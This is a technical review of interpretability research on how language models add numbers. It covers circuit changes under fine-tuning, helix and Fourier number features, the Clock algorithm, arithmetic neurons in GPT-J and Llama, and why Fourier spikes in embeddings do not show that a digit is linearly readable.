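The comparison between edges and nodes is weaker evidence than it looks. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one edge. Five percent of 80,000 edges is 4,000, or about 20 per component on average. Fine-tuning could replace most of a component's edges and the component would still count as unchanged. Almost any disturbance, even a random one, would therefore change edges at a higher rate than nodes. The rate also counts an edge twice if it drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next, so it doesn't measure how much the final circuit differs from the first.

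Circuits found with EAP-IG also vary when the model stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 random resamples of a dataset and used each to find a circuit. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Across three small models and three tasks, none of them arithmetic, the average overlap was 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, that means about 28% of the edges in one are missing from the other.

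*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a closer baseline, and it also keeps the top 5% of EAP-IG edges. It studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls a later estimate toward it. Models before and after instruction tuning shared 64–66% of these edges, while circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared 66–71%. Instruction tuning thus changed the edges only slightly more than switching between low and high anchors did.

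Wang and colleagues' result needs a similar baseline, ideally from a steadier method such as the one in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). Without it, an edge that fell from just above the 5% cut-off to just below it counts as much as an entirely new one.

Some of the edge changes do seem to matter, however. Wang and colleagues built CircuitLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives rank 32 to the five layers with the most edge changes and rank 8 to the others. It reached 82.7% accuracy on addition and subtraction within 300, against 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. The gap was wider on sequences, at 92.2% against 81.7%. If the edge changes were only noise, choosing layers by them should work no better than choosing at random. But on both tasks CircuitLoRA also trained the chosen layers at a higher learning rate, so the comparison is fair only if the random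 layers had the same advantage.

### What the circuits can show about Fourier features

Wang and colleagues did not measure Fourier features, and their method makes it hard to infer anything about them from the addition circuits. The problems 12 + 7 and 12 − 7 contain the same numbers, so the token embeddings of 12 and 7 are identical in both runs. For anything an edge carries directly from those embeddings, e_corr − e_clean is zero, so the score is zero even if the model depends completely on that information. EAP-IG can still find later edges whose activations depend on the operation, such as an edge from an MLP layer whose output represents 19 in one run and 5 in the other.

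For least common multiples, sequences and linear functions, the corruption alters a number, so those circuits can include edges that carry number features. But each edge gets one score for its whole activation, so a high score could come from the period-5 circle, the linear size term or something else. Finding out would require splitting the activation into the part in the Fourier planes and the rest, and scoring each part separately.

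The circuit study's results are therefore compatible with anything fine-tuning could have done to the features. The small changes in the early layers are only weak evidence that the number representations survived, since a representation can change without any edge entering or leaving the top 5%.

### The earlier view: small changes to old mechanisms

Before this study, the leading account was that fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's mechanisms in place. Jain and colleagues argued for this account in 2023 using small transformers whose abilities they could specify. They compiled some from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

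In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, a model learned to count particular letters in a string. In one version, 99.9% of its counting examples asked for a's and 0.1% for b's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, on strings that often or always had exactly one more b than a. The model appears to have solved this task by counting a's and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the inner layers.

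When retrained to count a's, the model recovered perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps. A model that had started out counting b's needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn the same task. The first model had evidently kept its ability to count a's after learning the new behaviour.

In the same experiments, fine-tuning also made a deeper change to a compiled model. Its attention moved away from the a's when the learning rate was high enough and the strings offered no shortcut. Fine-tuning may therefore make small, local changes when an existing ability is almost enough for the task. Whether this applies to addition depends on how much of a method for adding the pretrained model already has.

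Prakash and colleagues took the question to full-sized language models in 2024. Their prompts described seven boxes and the object in each, then asked what one of the boxes contained. They compared Llama-7B with Vicuna-7B, which had further training on conversations, and with two versions trained on arithmetic, Goat-7B (with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (without it). In Llama-7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that did the task as well as the whole model. They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average:

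| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with Llama-7B's 72 heads | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets with the same number of heads got almost nothing right. Running the old circuit inside the new model is a more direct test than counting shared edges. Wang and colleagues compared the circuits' structure instead.

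Prakash and colleagues then used cross-model patching to locate the improvement, copying the outputs of selected heads from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. Copying only the heads that fetch the object's name was enough for Llama-7B to match Goat-7B's accuracy. Copying the heads that pass on the object's position also helped considerably. Copying should have failed if the two models had encoded this information in unrelated ways.

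Yet Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had their own circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues emphasise the heads that stayed, and found that the additional ones do the same jobs. Counting heads as Wang and colleagues do would put the emphasis on the hundred or so that were added. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a new circuit.

The study also provides little evidence about how a model learns to add. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on arithmetic, but Prakash and colleagues tested them on tracking which objects are in which boxes, a task on which Llama-7B already scored far above the 14% expected by chance. Fine-tuning could have refined this existing skill and still built new circuits for arithmetic.

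### Old features, new connections

The two views are easier to reconcile with an exact definition of what fine-tuning adds. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, split the output of each fine-tuned layer into two parts. Let x₁ be the residual stream that enters the layer in the fine-tuned model, f₀ the layer before fine-tuning and f₁ the same layer afterwards. Then

f₁(x₁) = f₀(x₁) + D, where D = f₁(x₁) − f₀(x₁)

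The first part is what the pretrained layer would have output for the same input, and D is the change from fine-tuning. Nuti and colleagues start from an idealised model in which fine-tuning adds whole circuits to the old ones, so that D is the output of the new circuits. But the equation holds for any fine-tuned model, so a nonzero D is not evidence of a new circuit. If fine-tuning only made a layer's output 10% larger, D would be a tenth of the old output, even though no circuit had been added.

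What D depends on and where it points determine whether fine-tuning has sharpened an existing feature or created a new one. If D moves the number vectors within the existing period-5 plane, towards their ideal points on the circle, it sharpens the existing feature. If D adds a period-3 pattern that was nowhere in the residual stream before, fine-tuning has created a new feature.

A third possibility is that D responds to the old period-5 circle but writes its result somewhere new, for example in a direction that raises the logits of 98, 103 and 108. The feature is then old and the connection is new. The simplest example is a single weight matrix W, to which fine-tuning adds a correction ΔW. Let C₅ be the two columns of the helix matrix C that place numbers on the period-5 circle. If

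W · C₅ = 0 and ΔW · C₅ ≠ 0

the original matrix ignored the circle and the fine-tuned one uses it, although C₅ itself has not changed. A mod-5 probe on the vectors entering this layer would give the same κ before and after fine-tuning. An edge-finding method could correctly report a new connection. Reuse of features and construction of circuits are compatible in this sense.

A layer can also behave differently without any change to its own weights, because earlier layers send it something different. If x₀ is the residual stream entering the layer in the pretrained model, the total change in its output is

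f₁(x₁) − f₀(x₀) = D + [f₀(x₁) − f₀(x₀)]

The term in brackets is the old layer's response to a new input. Cross-model patching copies both terms together, so the experiment on boxes can't show whether the heads that fetch the object improved or only received better information about its position. A patching experiment on addition would have the same ambiguity.

### Tracing the gain through the model

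In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M on 1,024 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and used cross-model patching to trace the resulting gain. Accuracy rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%, so Asiaee measured the probability that the model gave to the reference solution. Copying the five most useful of 408 components into the base model recovered 34% of the gain, and copying sixteen recovered 69%. Copying all the attention heads recovered 73.5%, so the full gain also needed the MLP layers. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, five components recovered 93%.

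The gain on word problems was thus much more spread out, as one might expect if fine-tuning had adjusted many connections. But this is weak evidence about addition, because the reference solutions average 98 tokens and much of the gain could come from their wording and format.

The experiment gives clearer evidence that the amount of change is a poor measure of importance. When Asiaee chose components by how much their activations had changed, the patched model did worse on GSM8K than when components were chosen at random. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in sentiment classification, translation and question answering, where the layers that changed most were not those with the most causally important components. EAP-IG scores are less prone to this problem because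 they account for how sensitive the output is to each edge, but counting changed edges still gives vital and marginal edges the same weight.

Asiaee also trained LoRA adapters of equal parameter count on different blocks of layers. On GSM8K, adapters on blocks chosen by patching ended with a slightly higher loss than adapters on random blocks (1.310 against 1.278), and spreading the adapter over all the blocks gave the lowest loss (1.227). This makes the success of CircuitLoRA harder to interpret, because the best places to train need not be the places that account for the gain.

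The strongest evidence that fine-tuning does more than sharpen periodic features comes from Todd and colleagues. They copied only the sharpened Fourier planes of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B into the original model, which raised its accuracy on month arithmetic only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

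## Do pretrained models already add with these features before fine-tuning?

If a base model already adds by combining periodic features, fine-tuning needs to create less new mechanism, and reuse becomes the simpler explanation of its effect. GPT-2-XL is a poor model for testing this because it could hardly add without solved examples. Larger pretrained models add well enough to study. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation in three of them, and Feucht and colleagues studied one of the three again a year later. Both groups conclude that the models turn Fourier features of two numbers into Fourier features of their sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied much the same models but concluded that they add with a large collection of narrow rules.

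### Patching the helix into a sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The prompts included an instruction, such as "Output ONLY a number", but no solved examples. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. So GPT-J can add two-digit numbers without solved examples, although it needed four in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

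They fitted the helix separately to each layer's residual stream at the position of a number, trying every combination of one to four periods. The helix fit the output of GPT-J's first layer much better than it fit the token embeddings. So in this model, the embedding table and the first layer together produce the representation used for adding.

A good fit shows only that the numbers lie near a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to add, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector for one number in a sum with the helix formula's vector for another. For example, they replaced the 20 in 20 + 93 with 15 and measured how much the logit of the new answer, 108, rose. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve. For comparison, they inserted the real vector for 15, which sets a rough ceiling, and three approximations of similar size to the helix: the first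 nine principal components, a polynomial in the number with powers up to nine, and the circles without the linear term. They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer for the real vector, and the largest rise for each approximation as a percentage of that.

| Task for the number a | Rise with the real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
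|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

On addition, the helix comes closest to matching the real vector, ahead of the principal components and far ahead of the polynomial. The principal components are a demanding comparison because no other nine directions capture as much of the variation between number vectors. Although the helix captures less of that variation, it retains more of the information the model uses to add.

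The circles alone do nearly as well as the full helix, but GPT-J may still use size. Each number from 0 to 99 has its own point on the period-100 circle, so this circle also encodes size, and the experiment provides little evidence about what the linear term contributes for the operands.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked that the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it still beat the principal components. Patching had no useful effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. When they fitted the period-100 circle without any number ending in 3, the vector for 93 still landed between those for 89 and 95.

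Patching shows that the helix is enough to change the model's answer. In an ablation test of whether the model also needs the helix, removing only the helix directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the number's whole 4,096-dimensional vector. Patching gave similar results in Pythia and Llama, where the helix and the circles worked better than the other approximations at most sizes.

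### Where the fit weakens

The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation, and on division it only ties with the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the number vectors contain further structure used in these tasks. Fine-tuning a model on division could therefore change its number representation in ways that a helix fit would not capture.

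The period-2 finding is also less secure than the others. GPT-J's spectrum has a peak at period 2 when the analysis covers 360 numbers but not when it covers 361. This is at least partly because the transform of an odd count of numbers has no frequency of exactly 1/2, so a pure even-odd pattern splits between the two nearest frequencies, and each of those peaks has only about 64% of the original height. A large peak would still be visible after that reduction, so the period-2 feature in GPT-J is probably small. This agrees with the fitted helix, where the circles shrink as the period gets shorter. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the spectrum as preliminary and rely instead on the patching and on neurons that respond to period 2 later in the model.

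There is also a break at 100. The first principal component of GPT-J's number vectors rises in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumps, so three-digit numbers seem to lie in a different space. The study therefore uses only two-digit operands. But 4,950 of the 10,000 sums, including 15 + 93, are 100 or more, so any helix for the answer has to cover both ranges.

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) studied sums between 200 and 999 in Llama-3-8B. Yan looked for activation directions at the last position of the prompt that change one digit of the answer, for instance from 423 to 453. A direction learned from answers in the 400s changed the tens digit of other answers in the 400s, but mostly failed when the hundreds digit was different. It worked on those answers after Yan applied a rotation estimated from the data, but random rotations did not help.

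A helix would produce some of this, because raising the last digit moves a number along its period-100 circle in a direction that depends on the tens digit. Yan did not fit a helix, so this is only a possible connection. But the result suggests that Llama's representation of three-digit answers is orderly, even if one fixed set of digit directions can't describe it.

### The Clock algorithm, step by step

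Kantamneni and Tegmark call their proposed method the Clock algorithm, a name they took from research on one-layer transformers that learned modular addition. It adds numbers by adding their angles, as one adds hours on a clock face. GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and for 15 + 93 the proposed steps are:

1. The positions of 15 and 93 each come to hold a helix for their own number.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position, at the equals sign.
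3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the two helices into a helix for 108.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, helped by a few attention heads, read this helix and raise the logit of 108.

The copying step involves few attention heads. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads restored 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 carry the helices of the operands. Five, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, pass the helix of the sum to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the heads' outputs with matching helices, they kept almost 80% of the effect.

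MLPs can affect the logits directly or through later layers. Eleven MLPs account for 95% of their total effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix of the sum describes the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect runs through later layers. From layer 19 on, it describes them less well, and more of the effect goes straight to the logits. This is consistent with layers 14 to 18 building the sum and the later layers reading it out. At some layers, the nine-term helix of the sum reproduces the effect of the last position's vector better than 27 principal components do.

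About 1% of GPT-J's MLP neurons (4,587) are enough to solve 80% of the addition problems a + b when the rest are held at their average values. The inputs to these neurons vary periodically with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a sum of such waves and a linear term to each neuron's input. The model kept about 75% of its performance when they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values. The fits depend mostly on a and b in layers 14 to 18, and mostly on a + b in later layers.

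What they could not show is how step 3 works. Simply adding the two helices is not enough. On the period-10 circle, 15 is at 180° and 93 at 108°. Even if both circles lie in the same plane, the sum of the two vectors points to 144°, halfway between them, and the answer 108 belongs at 288°. Adding the angles takes multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

An MLP can approximate such products because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses identities like this one, but they could not isolate the computation. Their study therefore gives good evidence about the inputs and outputs of layers 14 to 18, but much less about the algorithm that turns one into the other.

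### GPT-J's errors and the reason for circles

GPT-J's wrong answers support the last step of the Clock. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant evidence that these errors come from forgotten carries, because answers that are 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits of the operands added up to 10 or more.

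They instead trace the errors to how GPT-J reads out the answer. Across the possible answers, GPT-J's logits vary most often with period 10, so 98 and 118 score highly whenever 108 does. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which makes 98 a more likely error than 118. This goes further than Zhou and colleagues' evidence from prompted models, which could not rule out forgotten carries.

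The linear direction alone would not be precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, and it accounted for 99.7% of the variation along the line. Yet when they used positions on this line to add numbers, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were correct, while GPT-J itself solves more than 80% of them. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that slight noise can turn 58 into 59, an error that the short-period features protect against.

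The case for the Clock is weakest in Llama. The helix describes Llama's operands well, but the helix of the sum fits noticeably worse at the last position than it does in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that language models probably combine several algorithms, and that Llama's different type of MLP probably favours some that the other two models lack. They did not investigate further, so their results left open how Llama-3.1-8B adds. This matters because Todd and colleagues used that model in their before-and-after comparison.

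### One way of adding for months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions that don't look like sums, such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though its vectors for the months form a circle, with February halfway round from August.

Their main tool is distributed alignment search, a refinement of activation patching. It learns a small subspace of the residual stream (at most 16 dimensions here) and patches only the part of the vector inside it. If the subspace holds the starting month, patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. They trained subspaces separately for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition.

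In all four tasks, the change from inputs to answer happens in the layer 18 MLP at the last position. Just before this MLP, patching the starting month works in 93.4% of cases and patching the number of months works in 97.5%. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and patching the answer works instead, in 85.2% of cases for months and 96.6% for addition. The separation is less clear in plain addition, where patching a or b before the MLP works only a little over 60% of the time. There is no sign of a circle for the resulting month, weekday or hour at layer 18, and one becomes reliably detectable at the last position only in layers 22 to 25.

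Yan's experiments on Llama-3-8B find a similar boundary with a coarser method, which replaces the whole vector at the last position with the one from another problem. This has no effect on the answer up to layer 16, but from layer 17 onward the model gives the other problem's answer every time. Yan describes this as the point after which the model writes its result. However, the vector could equally carry two numbers that the model has yet to add, so the boundary may only mark where both numbers have reached that position. Patching small subspaces distinguishes these possibilities and places the addition in layer 18.

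Patching between tasks is a better test, because a search that optimises for an effect can find directions that the model seldom uses. Feucht and colleagues had trained each subspace on only one task. If the two tasks share a representation, patching the sum from 6 + 8 into a question about months should give February, and at layer 18 it usually did. For months, the success rate was close to Llama's normal accuracy. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into a sum made Llama answer 14. When two month questions had the same answer, March, but different sums, patching gave 3 for one and 15 for the other.

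This reverse patch worked for a little over 60% of examples, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, as successes. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months. The confusion is also unsurprising given the helix, because 14 and 114 share a point on a period-100 circle.

The results for weekdays were less consistent. Numbers patched from weekday questions came out four too high, as though Monday were day 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

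### Correct sums behind wrong months

Patching also helps explain why Llama gets many of these questions wrong. For example, Llama may name the wrong month when asked what month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues patched from such failed prompts into ordinary sums, Llama gave the correct sum (30 in this example, since October is month 10) in 63% of interventions. The patch worked about as often for months in general, so the sum seems to be nearly as reliable on prompts that Llama fails as on those it gets right.

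The errors must then come mostly from converting the sum to a month. Llama's accuracy supports this, since it is 100% when the sum is 12 or less, but 55.0% when the sum has to wrap around to a new year and 30.8% when it passes 24. Fine-tuning on months, as Todd and colleagues did, could greatly improve accuracy by improving this conversion, without changing how the model adds.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave it three-digit sums, half of which it got wrong, and trained probes that read the first digit of the correct answer from its late layers with more than 90% accuracy. A probe that could use only an angle in a plane did as well as a small neural network, which suggests that the model represents the digit as a position on a circle.

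Sun and colleagues think it unlikely that the probes do the addition themselves, because the operands are easy to read in layer 5 but the probes can't find the answer until much later. They suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the answer that the model fails to decode. The same caution applies to the 63%, since the layers that handle "a + b =" may be able to use a patched sum more easily than those that have to produce a month. And because Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, its results are weaker evidence than Llama's of what pretraining alone provides.

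### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they picked the 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, whose output lies largely in the subspace for the sum. The neurons that met the same cut-off for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except one for hours.

They set the 28 neurons to zero, and in a separate run kept them and set every other neuron in that MLP to zero:

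| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

These few neurons account for most of the MLP's contribution to addition. Without them, Llama still solves nearly a quarter of the sums, far more than chance, so it has other ways to reach an answer.

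The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10, for example, responds to both 06:00 and 16:00. None has period 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. Each neuron writes to the plane with the same period as its response. The list of 28 neurons probably lacks some with long periods, since most of the errors in the run with only those neurons came from sums of two large numbers.

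Each neuron in a group contributes part of the group's output. Six neurons have period 5, and each pushes the residual stream in its own direction on the period-5 plane. For "four hours after 18:00", these pushes add up to a vector that points roughly to the position of 22. Two other neurons handle parity. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

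Llama's type of MLP may supply the multiplication that is missing from the account of GPT-J. Each neuron computes two linear projections of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies it by the other. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons draw one projection mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. Such a neuron could compute something close to cos α · cos β. That product also contains an unwanted cos(α − β) term, which a second neuron computing sin α · sin β could cancel. This would explain why the neurons work in groups. Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the neurons combine the products this way, and in plain addition all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both projections.

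They tested whether the Fourier planes can steer the answer. They trained probes on addition to find the planes, then used them to rewrite the sum in other tasks. Changing the sum from 7 to 6, for example, should change July to June. This worked on average, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and results varied between prompts. Steering largely failed on "three months after January" and mostly succeeded on "seven months after January". If the later layers used only the planes at layer 18, a rewrite at normal size should have been enough.

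### Addition by many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, again without arithmetic fine-tuning. Their account of which components do what is close to Kantamneni and Tegmark's. A few attention heads carry the numbers to the last position, and MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, these components account for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right, and from layer 16 on, a probe can read the answer at the last position.

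The studies disagree about what the neurons do. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers are enough for each of the four basic operations. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responds to every pair of numbers and found patterns that look like separate rules of thumb. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, so it helps with 226 − 68. Each rule slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit it, and the combined increase is largest for the correct answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

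The bag of heuristics includes periodic neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists five types of rule in the bag: a range of values, a remainder, a pattern of digits, two identical operands, and a small set of results in division. For example, a rule that responds when the first number is even is a remainder rule. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a role in addition but call them "only a partial view", because the model also relies on many other features and on rules that build on them.

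To test the idea, they sorted neurons by rule and removed them. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule predicted at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most, and 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other prompts. For a given prompt, removing neurons from rules that apply to it hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that don't.

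Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B had more neurons with applicable rules on the problems it got wrong than on those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly lower. If the model failed because it lacked a suitable rule, it should have had fewer such neurons on the problems it got wrong.

### Do neurons grouped by period decide between the two?

A neuron with period 10 fits both the heuristics described in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and the algorithm described in the Clock papers, though *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), another study of Llama, places these papers in opposing camps. The neuron responds most strongly to sums with a particular last digit, say 8. Researchers who look only at the prompts with the highest response will record the rule "the result ends in 8" whether the neuron follows a smooth wave or a sharp yes-or-no test. The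 six period-5 neurons don't distinguish between the two accounts either, because if several independent rules all favour answers with the right remainder, their combined output will also point to the right place on the circle.

The patching between tasks is more informative. A few dimensions of the residual stream can carry 14 from a question about August into an unrelated sum. This is good evidence that Llama computes the sum as an intermediate result and reads it afterwards, because there would be no reason to expect such a transfer if Llama only had rules that lead from particular pairs of inputs to favoured answers. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 could be one of the components that read the sum, since it is in layer 24, after the layer where the addition takes place. However, a plot of its response against the two inputs looks the same whether it helps to compute the result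 or only reads it.

So the heuristics account is more convincing as a description of how later layers turn a sum into an answer than of how Llama's layer 18 adds. Small contributions from many neurons that each respond to a range or a remainder are quite compatible with the last step of the Clock algorithm.

The Clock doesn't explain everything, either. Neurons that respond when the two operands are equal have no role in it. In GPT-J, modeling the neurons as smooth waves kept only about 75% of their performance, so less regular rules may also contribute. The tenfold scaling in Llama is also compatible with such rules. Nikankin and colleagues also cover multiplication and division, where nobody has shown a comparable set of neurons and the helix did worst in GPT-J.

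*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in addition and subtraction, and shows by intervention that each group controls its own digit. It takes an intermediate position, concluding that this is compatible with heuristics but "far more organized" than earlier research had suggested. The period groups in Llama fit that description well.

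The arithmetic neurons are present before any fine-tuning. Nikankin and colleagues tracked them through the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, the earliest saved version with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. At each stage, the rule neurons that lasted to the final step supplied on average 79% of the rules' contribution, and removing 25 rule neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Pythia evidently kept its early method and added to it over the next 120,000 steps. A short period of fine-tuning might do the same, although training only on sums puts far more pressure on the arithmetic neurons than training on general text does.

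## Does a periodic pattern in the embeddings mean the model can use it?

Patching gives direct evidence that several larger models use periodic features to add. The evidence that GPT-2-XL inherited such features is weaker because it comes mostly from Fourier spikes in the pretrained embeddings. Zhou and colleagues took these spikes as a sign that pretraining had taught the model something useful about numbers. Fu and colleagues, the same four researchers plus Mikhail Belkin, later found that embeddings can have strong spikes even when no linear probe can read a number's last digit from them.

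### Why a spike is not enough

For T = 10 there are ten residue classes, one for each last digit, and each class has an average vector. Fu and colleagues prove that Φ(T), the total power at the harmonics of period T, equals N times the average squared distance between the class averages and the overall average. Their theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ(T) is zero, no linear probe can classify numbers by their remainder modulo T better than chance.
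2. For any T of at least 2, any amount of power C and any margin ε above zero, there are embeddings with Φ(T) greater than C for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

Power at period T is therefore necessary for separable residue classes, but not sufficient.

The first part holds because all the class averages are the same when the power is zero. Probes such as logistic regression then can't beat chance, because their best fit gives the vector no weight. A cut chosen only for accuracy still could, if the classes had lopsided distributions. Suppose three even numbers lie at 1, 1 and −2 on a line, and three odd numbers at −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average zero, but a cut at zero puts four of the six on the correct side. This exception hardly matters for language models, because their number embeddings have plenty of power at the periods in dispute.

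A probe needs class averages that are far apart and, more importantly, numbers within each class that stay close together. Within-class scatter measures how widely the numbers in a class spread around their average. If the vectors for 8, 18, 108 and so on are widely scattered, a small difference between their average and the average for numbers ending in 7 does little to help classify any one of them.

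To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues put every number on a line at the position

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. For T = 10, n mod T is the last digit and ⌊n/T⌋ is the number without its last digit, so 108 lies at 8A + 10B. The constant A sets the distance between neighbouring last digits, and B sets how far a number moves when it grows by ten. With A = 5 and the numbers from 0 to 999, three values of B give:

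| B | Position of 99 | Position of 108 | Position of 118 | Power at period 10 relative to neighbouring frequencies | Best linear accuracy for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 45.27 | 40.30 | 40.33 | 2.8 million times | 100% |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 100 times | 10.9% |
| 31 | 324 | 350 | 381 | 2.6 times | 10.9% |

The power at period 10 is the same in every row. Raising B increases the scatter within each class but moves all ten class averages by the same amount, so the distances between those averages stay fixed.

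When B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 8 all lie between 40 and 43, and those ending in 9 lie between 45 and 48. Nine thresholds separate the ten last digits perfectly. When B is 5, the numbers 99, 108 and 117 all land on the same point, so no classifier can tell them apart. The 1,000 numbers occupy only 109 points, and no two numbers at the same point have the same last digit. A classifier can therefore label at most one number per point correctly, which limits it to 109 correct answers out of 1,000.

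Fu and colleagues plot the cases B = 0.03 and B = 31. At B = 31, the power at period 10 is only 2.6 times that of its neighbours, which might not count as a spike. With B = 5 in the same formula, the peak is a hundred times as high as its neighbours, but the last digit is still almost unreadable.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the direction of the scatter matters as much as its size. If A and B were perpendicular vectors instead of numbers, a probe that used only the component along A could separate the last digits perfectly, however large B became. A power spectrum sums over all the entries of the vector, so it determines the total scatter within the classes but not whether that scatter lies along the directions that separate them.

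Fu and colleagues measure separability with Fisher's discriminant, which is the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction. Even if the power and the smallest within-class variance are known, the discriminant can vary by a factor of T − 1 times the condition number, the ratio of the largest within-class variance to the smallest. In one network they trained, the condition number was 8,569, so for T = 10 the discriminant could vary by a factor of about 77,000.

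### Spikes without a model

The frequencies of numbers in ordinary text are enough to produce the spikes. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number token occurs, ran the Fourier transform on the counts, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. This is probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours, so the counts rise and fall with the last digit.

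A model that learned only how common each number is would therefore have the same peaks. It could store that information along a single direction, which would separate 100 from 101 but would help little in telling 103 from 107. The group found the peaks in every system they examined, from the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

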